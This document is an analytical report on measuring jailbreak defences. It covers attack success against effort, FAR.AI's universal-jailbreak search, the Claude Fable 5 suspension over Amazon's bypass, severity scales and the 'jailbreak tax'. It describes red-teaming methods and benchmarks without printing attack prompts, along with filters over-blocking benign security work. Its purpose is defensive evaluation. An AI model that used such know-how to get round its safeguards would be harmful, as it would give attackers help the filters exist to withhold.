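A developer needs two sets of harmless requests to measure false positives. Ordinary traffic shows how many users a patch affects. Harmless requests that resemble the attack, like the paired prompts in Scale AI's benchmark, show whether the filter can tell them from the attack. Neither set can replace the other, because a patched filter might block half of all harmless role-play while hardly changing how much ordinary traffic it blocks overall.

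The sample of ordinary traffic has to be large because false positives are rare. A developer would need about 47,000 harmless conversations for each version of the filter to have an 80% chance of detecting that a patch had doubled the rate from 0.05% to 0.10% (fewer if both versions screen the same conversations). Sensitive harmless requests need a much smaller sample because filters block them more often. Miah and colleagues found that the Llama model fully answered 93.0% of such requests with no defense, 93.3% after their training, and only 53.1% with a rival method, STAIR. STAIR also more than halved the success rate of attacks, so a test that used only attacks would have shown the improvement and missed the drop in answers to harmless requests.

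For agents, a tester should also check whether the agent finishes the user's task. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, along with any data the agent needs from it. In one test, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but Help Net Security reports that the agent finished the user's task only 16% of the time.

The time from report to verified fix should run until a tester confirms that the deployed system blocks the attack. By this standard, OpenAI's last update to GPT-5.5 would still count as unverified. A short delay is good for users, but it doesn't show how much the patch covers. The delay also understates how long the system was exposed, because attackers may have used the jailbreak for weeks before anyone reported it.

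### Success as a curve against effort

An attack success rate means little without the number of tries behind it. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 2% chance of breaking the filter on each try has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. All of these figures describe the same filter, so a tester should report success at several levels of effort and plot the results as a curve.

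Miah and colleagues give three points on such a curve for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack program that invents its own single-message jailbreaks. Each figure is the share of harmful requests that the program got the model to answer.

| Model | Within 3 tries | Within 5 tries | Within 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TRACE | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% |

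A tester who stopped after three tries would report that the defence cut attack success by 83%, but after ten tries the reduction was 58%. The attack's success rate against the defended model was still rising almost in proportion to the number of tries when the test ended, so we cannot assume that it would level off at 38%.

Real curves differ from the formula because tries are not independent. Some requests are harder to get answered than others, so the curve flattens once the easy ones have been answered. If every request had been equally hard, the undefended model's 67.5% after three tries would have implied about 98% after ten, but the actual figure was 91%. Attackers who learn from each failure, as in Jain and colleagues' contests, make the curve steeper because their later tries are more likely to work.

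People differ even more than requests do, so a per-message average is a poor description of both those who break a filter and those who don't. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 participants in the company's public red-teaming contests sent 5.7 million messages, about 2.8% of which produced a break. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent that many would be virtually certain to succeed, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever did. Some of the others may have sent a few messages and left. But those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, so a minority evidently had techniques they could reuse.

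Gray Swan launched the tracker in December 2026. Its prompt-injection score allows 15 attempts, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, these are 15 different attacks, not repeats of one. A limit on attempts is necessary because almost any model fails eventually. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in an earlier Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke all of them. A test that recorded only whether any attack succeeded would have given all 13 models the same score.

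An attack success rate for a single number of attempts doesn't show how the rate changes with more attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives two rates for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. The second is somewhat lower than the roughly 3% that 15 independent attempts would have given. The attempts came from a stock of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, so the test measures resistance to a variety of known attacks rather than to someone who uses 15 attempts to study the model.

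The tracker's scores for chemical and biological safeguards use a different limit, the chance of a break within one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% in biology is therefore not directly comparable to the 2.3% that Gemini 4 Argon scored for prompt injection. A 2.9% chance per attempt would grow to about 36% over 15 independent attempts. iAfrica reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the one-attempt scores understate a persistent attacker's chance of success.

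Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a published conflict-of-interest policy, but it also runs private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL still got the worst prompt-injection score. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes high scores more credible but the items harder for outsiders to check.

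Tests with single messages and tests with whole conversations can rank models quite differently. In Cisco's study, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with 24.7% of attacks that could continue after a refusal. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Extra messages can't make an attacker worse off, because the attacker can always begin with the same single message. The two tests must therefore have used different attacks, so their results don't belong on the same curve of attack success against effort. To draw that curve, a tester has to measure the same attacker at increasing levels of effort.

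SC Media also lists Cisco's advice to hold back a new model for review if the most successful kinds of attack succeed more often than before by over three percentage points. This check would catch patches that make old attacks work again, but it needs a large sample. Cisco ran about 97 conversations per model. With samples that small, chance alone could easily produce a six-point difference for an attack that works a quarter of the time.

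### The cost of each success

A developer may also want one number that combines success with effort. Miah and colleagues use the cost per success,

cost per success = b / ASR

where b is the average effort an attacker spends on each harmful request, including the ones that never get answered, and ASR is the share of requests that do. They then divide by the same figure for the undefended model. A ratio of 5 means that each success takes five times as much effort as it would without the defence.

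Suppose AutoDAN-Turbo makes up to ten tries at each of 100 harmful requests. By the averages Miah and colleagues report, it makes about 350 tries against the undefended Llama model and gets 91 answers, or 3.9 tries per answer. Against the model with TRACE, it makes 800 tries and gets 38 answers, or 21 tries per answer, about 5.4 times as many. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B, another small model they trained this way, gives a ratio of between 15 and 16.

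The average number of tries per success usually depends less than the success rate on how many tries the tester allows. Suppose the tester makes up to k independent tries on each request, stopping at the first success, and each try has probability p of succeeding. The average number of tries per request is (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p, and dividing it by the success rate, 1 − (1 − p)^k, leaves 1/p. With a 2% chance per try, each success therefore takes 50 tries on average, whether the tester gives up after ten or after a thousand. Real tries aren't independent, so the limit does have some effect on this measure.

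The ratio becomes unreliable when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues' ratios for the seven conversational attacks range from 3.1 to 122, and the 122 depends on two successes in 120 requests. A version from earlier in training let through three and scored 83. The units also vary, since effort is counted in messages for some attacks and in complete attempts for others. Averaging the seven ratios would be misleading because an attacker can switch to whichever method the defence handles worst.

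None of these attackers had studied TRACE, and Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the format of the model's risk notes might be able to manipulate them. To evaluate a patch, it is more useful to compare the filter with the version just before it. Attacking a filtered model might take 20 times as much effort as attacking an undefended one, even though the filter's latest patch added nothing.

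### A price in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues combined 67 techniques, of which 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to it, 17 change its form and six are follow-up messages. These allow more than 100 million combinations. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer built 500 by hand. The testers then tried all 1,500 on each model, with a set of 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

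To save money, they screened the combinations in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of the five subjects, and kept it for a subject only if it worked on at least four. It then had to work on half of 24 other requests in that subject. They tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%. The first stage took 60,000 requests per model, compared with 540,000 for testing every combination in full. It also rejected few good attacks, since a combination that worked 75% of the time would pass it about 97% of the time.

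| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Skill made more difference than the dollar figures suggest. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, so someone with that person's experience would probably succeed with the first or second combination they tried. The expert did better mostly by leaving out techniques that rarely help, and had not tailored the combinations to any model.

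The price of a jailbreak also depends heavily on how it is calculated. For Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides the spending by the number of jailbreaks found and gets $24. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. With an allowance for near-duplicates, that cost is $206 if the attacker tries each idea on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. It rises to $954 if the attacker tests every idea in full. The order of the models barely changes between methods, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting the cost of an attack. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

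Software graded the answers. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Timm and colleagues say the misses don't change the ranking, but the misses do make the 75% threshold stricter than it appears. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed a third of real successes, even a combination that always worked would score only 67%.

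The misses can't have fallen that evenly, because the same grader counted ten universal jailbreaks in biology by the expert for Grok 4.3. Still, random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the grader's errors make this weaker evidence of good safeguards than it looks. Those errors probably don't explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI, because people who read 200 randomly chosen responses from two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, eventually judged that none was a real jailbreak.

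A test should cover subjects that the developer may not have been working on. For example, the change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 would look like a successful fix in a test limited to biology, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI left out adaptive search because running it across so many combinations would have taken too many resources. Timm and colleagues note that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. AISI's testers, who had much more information about the safeguards, did break GPT-5.6 Sol within hours.

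FAR.AI therefore presents its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which uses the same set of techniques, as a minimum requirement. A model that fails can be broken with common methods that other developers already defend against, but passing doesn't rule out vulnerability to other attacks. A developer who has just patched a filter could use the standard's attacks as the held-out set, as long as the filter wasn't trained on them.

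### What zero successes prove

Random search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 draws, but some may still exist. If a fraction p of all combinations work, the chance that 1,000 draws all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test rules out higher values of p with 95% confidence. The usual shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

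In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 working jailbreaks. The test can't show whether the true number is 300,000, a dozen or none. Running ten times as many draws would lower the limit only to 30,000. The calculation also assumes that every combination is equally likely to be drawn and that the grader recognises every universal jailbreak. If the grader missed half of them, the limit would double.

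The zeros do show a large difference between models. About 6.3% of random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, so Fable 5's rate is probably at most a twentieth of Grok's.

The $14,200 comes from the same reasoning. If at most three combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker drawing at random will need at least 333 draws on average, and the $14,200 is FAR.AI's estimate of what that search would cost. At a rate of three in 1,000, about a quarter of attackers would find a universal jailbreak within their first 100 draws. FAR.AI gives the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found nothing. The figure therefore depends more on how many combinations the testers tried than on how strong each model is.

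The same calculation works for hours of expert testing. If a team searches a patched filter for 300 hours and finds nothing, it can be 95% confident that equally skilled people would need more than 100 hours on average to break it, assuming breaks turn up at a steady rate. The rate may not be steady, because testers learn how a system works as they spend time on it and may be close to a break when their budget runs out.

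A test that already finds no jailbreaks can't detect further improvement. FAR.AI's test also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, so the leaderboard can't show whether their successors are harder to break. To measure the effect of a patch on models like these, a developer needs attackers who can sometimes beat the unpatched version, which at present means human experts or adaptive search.

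## How serious is a given bypass?

FAR.AI's search measures the cost of finding a jailbreak, but not how much harm someone could do with one. A bypass may enable a whole class of cyberattacks, or only a routine task that the filter blocked as a precaution. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one bypass was, and one of the world's most capable AI models was offline for nearly three weeks.

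### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with what it calls its strongest safeguards to date. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

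Researchers at Amazon then found a way past them. Given their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of Amazon's report, and on the evening of 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive. The directive took effect at once and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

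Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the classifier blocks.

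Most public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company says the directive cited national security but gave no details, and that officials had so far described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company argued that a narrow bypass should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic does think the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

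Test results support Anthropic's point about the standard. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a rule requiring guardrails that nobody can bypass would have barred all of those systems.

But officials also had good reasons to be cautious. They learned of the bypass within three days of the launch, and Anthropic would not give the public the less protected version of the same model. A narrow bypass can be the first sign of a broader one. The company that assured officials the reported bypass was minor had a lot to lose from a suspension. The government could reverse a suspension within weeks, but nobody could take back a dangerous exploit once an attacker had it.

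The end of the controls doesn't show who was right. The government may have come to agree that the bypass was minor, or it may only have wanted Anthropic to block the technique first.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor mainly by comparing Fable 5 with other models. It reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic added that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. If so, Amazon's technique gave attackers no help that they couldn't already get elsewhere.

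Anthropic is the only source for the comparison. The company doesn't say how many tries each model had, or whether the testers pointed the weaker models to the right part of the code, which would make the flaws much easier to find.

Amazon's examples also set only a lower limit on what the bypass could do. Weaker models might match every example in the report even if the same technique could unlock much harder tasks. A more convincing test would start with vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find and check whether Amazon's technique lets Fable 5 find them too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but describes no test of this kind.

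Anthropic's account also changed between its two statements. On 12 June, it mentioned only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June. This matters because Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, which it wants Fable 5 to block, and classes finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk. Yet it describes everything the bypass unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description is reasonable if judged by uplift, since Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, but it is harder to reconcile with the company's list of high-risk requests.

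Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. This is a second-hand report of a general opinion, and it doesn't address how serious Amazon's bypass was. FAR.AI's independent result, published in July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, fits Anthropic's claim that broad jailbreaks of Fable 5 are hard to find, but FAR.AI did not set out to test Amazon's technique.

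Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk subjects, and cite the Fable 5 case. But the suspension in that case shows only how seriously officials took the bypass, not how much damage it could have done. Better support for their view is their point that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. A criminal with one target needs only the few kinds of help that the target requires, so a narrow jailbreak may be enough.

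### Why a filter blocks harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's other argument is that the bypass reached only the filter's safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks deliberately.

Suppose a filter scores every request from 0 to 1, and the truly dangerous requests score above 0.8. If the developer sets the blocking threshold at 0.8, an attacker can take a dangerous request that scores 0.85, reword it to lower its score to 0.75, and get it through. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, the range from 0.5 to 0.8 is a safety margin, and the filter still blocks the reworded request. Lowering a score by 0.1 then works only for requests that originally scored between 0.5 and 0.6, which were probably harmless.

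The margin doesn't help against a disguise that lowers the score by 0.35 or more, because the request that scored 0.85 then gets through. It also doesn't help when the filter gives a dangerous request a low score to begin with, as it might if a user split a harmful project into ordinary-looking pieces.

Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three types. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the margin, or sometimes slightly into the ambiguous requests beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic typically considers its severity low to moderate. The most serious type is the universal jailbreak. On 30 June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

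A filter with a wide margin blocks more requests, so people have more blocks to get past, and a cautious filter can accumulate more reported bypasses than a lax one. Suppose one filter blocks only 20 kinds of dangerous request, and testers get two of them through. Another filter blocks the same 20 kinds and 180 harmless ones, and testers get one dangerous kind and 18 harmless kinds through. The second filter has 19 bypasses and the first has two, but the second lets through one fewer kind of dangerous request. If Anthropic's account is right, a filter with no margin would have let Amazon's requests through, and there would have been no bypass to report.

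Security professionals bear much of the burden of the margin. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that existing tools can already find. They also block some plainly benign work, which can include debugging, analysing logs and studying how malicious software works. The company aims to block high-risk work such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

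The patch for Amazon's technique added to this burden. Anthropic said the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, but still trained a classifier to block that work. If Anthropic was right about the danger, the patch added little safety, although it may have helped persuade the government to lift the controls. With an agreed way to rate bypasses, the two sides might have decided that this one didn't need a patch.

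### Two proposed scales

Anthropic proposed a system for rating the severity of jailbreaks when it announced that Fable 5 would return. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* said the announcement was likely one of the year's more consequential posts on AI safety, more because of the dispute over the export controls than because of its technical details. Anthropic had published a fuller draft of the system by 3 July, when Mitchell reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026).

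The draft defines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
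- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but assessors can still raise its final level if that vulnerability is a new, critical flaw in widely used software. They can also raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if attackers could combine the technique with other known jailbreaks to do more damage.

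Adding the scores makes sense if each point means the danger is multiplied by the same factor. If the factor is 3, a jailbreak with two points on one axis and one on another is 3² × 3¹ = 27 times as dangerous as one with no points on either. A jailbreak that is both powerful and easy to obtain should get a high score, since harm depends on both what attackers can do and how many of them can do it.

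But adding up points can overrate a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability, if it is famous, easy and broadly applicable. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when the capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever it would have scored on the other axes.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. It became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover the flaw, the capability gain would have been large because no other tool could find it. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw, the gain is zero because every security scanner already detects it. That jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

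By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would also be rated CJS-0. If it consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, it was about as easy to find and use as a jailbreak could be, but that ease would not count toward the rating.

The rule suits a company that had just argued that a bypass of its own model added nothing. But other companies have since supported a similar approach. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published Version 1.0 of an industry framework. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* carries endorsements from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass. Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, said that Amazon had contributed to the framework and that bypasses "vary widely in their severity".

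Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's scores, which cover almost the same four subjects as Anthropic's, each rated from 0 to 3.

| What assessors judge | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
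| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can launch an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | The search needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look the technique up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while deployment and discovery measure likelihood. Assessors combine these into a final rating from low to critical. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, a total of 10. Another scores 3 for gain, 3 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 7. Adding the scores would rank the well-known jailbreak with a small gain above the secret one that unlocks a model's full abilities. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should limit how high a weak jailbreak can rank.

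AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol and Amazon's bypass are both confirmed bypasses of leading models, but AISI's would give an attacker far more if he could find them. They let the model find vulnerabilities and develop exploits over long tasks, with its abilities apparently intact, so they could score at or near 3 for capability gain on the Forum's scale. They would score low for ease of discovery because the testers could read the monitor's reasoning. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score 0 for capability gain and close to 3 for ease of discovery.

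The two drafts also define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic reserves it for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum gives it to any jailbreak that restores roughly what the model could do without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a model only slightly better than existing tools might therefore get the Forum's top score but a low one from Anthropic.

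Neither draft has a separate axis for what the jailbroken system can access. Kumari reports that Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, not just by the technique. The same jailbreak could do more damage on an agent connected to a company's customer records than on a chatbot with no tools.

It is also unclear whether two assessors would agree on a score. The Forum plans to test this and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises people not to rely on the framework yet. Tom's Hardware compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system companies use for software flaws. Resilient Cyber also looks for lessons in EPSS, which uses data on past attacks to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a particular software flaw. The likelihood half of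 the Forum's rating would be more convincing with similar data on which jailbreaks criminals actually use.

### A baseline that keeps moving

A jailbreak can add less capability over time, even if it stays the same, because the alternatives improve. The Frontier Model Forum made this point in an earlier report, noting that today's advanced cyber capabilities may later become common defensive practice.

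AISI estimates that open-weight models now trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

The gap was larger on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it covers fewer scenarios. The simulation also had no one defending the network.

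If the gap holds, open models would reach Fable 5's level between October 2026 and January 2027. A universal jailbreak that unlocked long network attacks would have given attackers a large capability gain in June 2026, but might give them little or none a year later, because they could download an open model and run it without a filter. A severity score therefore needs a date, and a developer with a long list of unpatched jailbreaks should score them again as other models improve.

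A jailbreak can get a low score even if the capability it unlocks is as harmful as ever. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak filters. Someone who can't get help from one model can jailbreak another, so a jailbreak of any single model gives no capability gain. Every company could rate its own jailbreak as zero and leave it unpatched, even though attackers would lose the capability if all five fixed their filters.

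This concern is realistic because filters differ so much. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can move to another. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way for one company to decide what to patch first, but it is less suitable for deciding how much protection the whole industry should provide. The objection is weaker in the Fable 5 case because Anthropic says other models found the flaws without any jailbreak.

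### Does a jailbroken model still perform well?

A jailbreak may also give attackers less than it seems to, because the prompts that get past the safeguards can make the model worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this loss the "jailbreak tax".

It is hard to measure on genuinely dangerous questions, since a tester can't safely check whether instructions for a bomb would work. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. In one variant, they reworded school mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that a model's ordinary safety training would make it refuse. The tax is the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

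jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight kinds of jailbreak on five sets of questions. Every jailbreak worked on models that had learned to refuse mathematics questions, but the accuracy of the answers fell by as much as 92%. A jailbreak with that large a drop would still count as a success in an ordinary attack success rate, even though most of its answers were wrong. The drop varied widely between jailbreaks, so 92% is the worst case for an attacker, not a typical one.

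The same formula makes some newer tests easier to compare. Cunningham and colleagues used difficult science questions to measure two attacks on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI turned blocking off and used cybersecurity tasks to measure the best jailbreak from its large automated search.

| Test | Score without the jailbreak | Score with it | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, first attack | 74% | 32% | 57% |
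| Claude Opus 4, second attack | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's best jailbreak | 83.6% | 83.0% | Under 1% |

OpenAI's result shows that a jailbreak can leave a model's abilities almost intact. But these tests used different models and tasks, so they don't show that the jailbreak tax is disappearing.

The attacks on Opus 4 made the model disguise its answers or reassemble scattered requests, extra work that can cause mistakes. Other jailbreaks don't require this. An attacker with several working jailbreaks can also try them on harmless questions and keep the one that degrades the answers least. The average loss in answer quality across published jailbreaks therefore overstates the loss for a skilled attacker. It may be more accurate for a novice who copies the first technique that works.

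Even a small jailbreak tax can matter in a long task. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all be right, and a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 85%. The tax on a single step is only about 11%, but the chance of getting every step right falls from 36% to 4%.

That calculation assumes that the attacker can't find and fix the mistakes. In cybersecurity, he often can, because he can run an exploit on his own computer and ask for another version if it fails. The tax then mostly means he needs more tries. A novice working on a biological weapon might not discover a wrong step until an experiment failed, and even then might not know which step was wrong. Anthropic's scale accounts for this by assigning a lower capability gain to a jailbreak if only an expert could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

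## When does a leaky filter still reduce risk?

A severity rating describes what an attacker could do with one jailbreak. The harm a filter prevents also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how long they keep trying. Depending on both, a filter that takes 20 hours to break might prevent almost all of the harm or almost none.

### A simple model of risk

Without a filter, the harm that a model adds in a year is roughly

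N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

and with a filter it is

N × s × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where N is the number of people who would try to misuse the model, p₁ is the chance that one of them succeeds with its help, p₀ is the chance of succeeding with other tools alone, and D is the average damage from a success. The difference p₁ − p₀ is the uplift. The last term, s, is the share of people who keep trying for longer than it takes to break the filter. The rest fall back on other tools. They still cause whatever harm they would have caused anyway, but the model adds nothing to it.

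*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. It adds up the results and multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for access through a public service and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because users can strip out the safeguards. In the simple model, s scales the harm in the same way to account for a filter.

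Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model. Of these, 900 give up after one hour, 90 after 10 hours, and 10 only after 1,000 hours. Breaking the filter takes 20 hours. The model raises the chance of success by one percentage point for anyone who gets through, and each success does $1 million of damage. Without the filter, the model adds 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million of expected harm a year. With the filter, only the ten most persistent people get through, and the model adds $100,000. The filter removes 99% of this expected harm, even though anyone willing to work at it for 20 hours can break it.

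Now suppose the total expected harm is still $10 million, but the ten most persistent people account for 95% of it because they are more likely to succeed or would do more damage. The filter stops the same 990 people, but they account for only $500,000 of the harm, so it removes 5% of the risk. A red team would get the same result in both cases, because it measures only the 20 hours needed to break the filter.

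| Cost to break the filter | People stopped | Risk removed if all are equally dangerous | Risk removed if the ten most persistent carry 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 hours | 900 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 20 hours | 990 | 99% | 5% |
| 500 hours | 990 | 99% | 5% |
| 2,000 hours | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Increasing the time needed to break the filter from 20 hours to 500 prevents no extra harm, because nobody in the example gives up between those two points. Real people's giving-up points would be spread more evenly, so a large increase would usually stop someone. But the value of a patch still depends on how much harm those people would have done. AISI's experts needed six or seven hours to break some recent systems. A filter that took everyone that long to break would stop only the first 900 people in the example, though a novice would probably take longer than an expert.

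The ten account for 95% of the harm only if each of them is about 1,900 times as dangerous as each of the others. That could be realistic for a project that takes months of work, since someone who gives up after an hour has almost no chance of finishing it. It is much less realistic for a scam email. A scammer may need only one answer, so the impatient people could do about as much harm as the persistent ones.

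People who persist for 1,000 hours may also be more skilled and need the model less. Suppose each of the ten would succeed 40% of the time without the model and 44% with it, while each of the other 990 would succeed 0.1% of the time without it and 1.1% with it. Without the model, the ten would account for four of about five expected successes. But the model adds only 0.4 expected successes among the ten and 9.9 among the 990. If every success does the same damage, a filter that stops only the 990 removes 96% of the harm that the model adds. So a filter can be useful even if it never stops the most dangerous people, as long as the model doesn't help them much.

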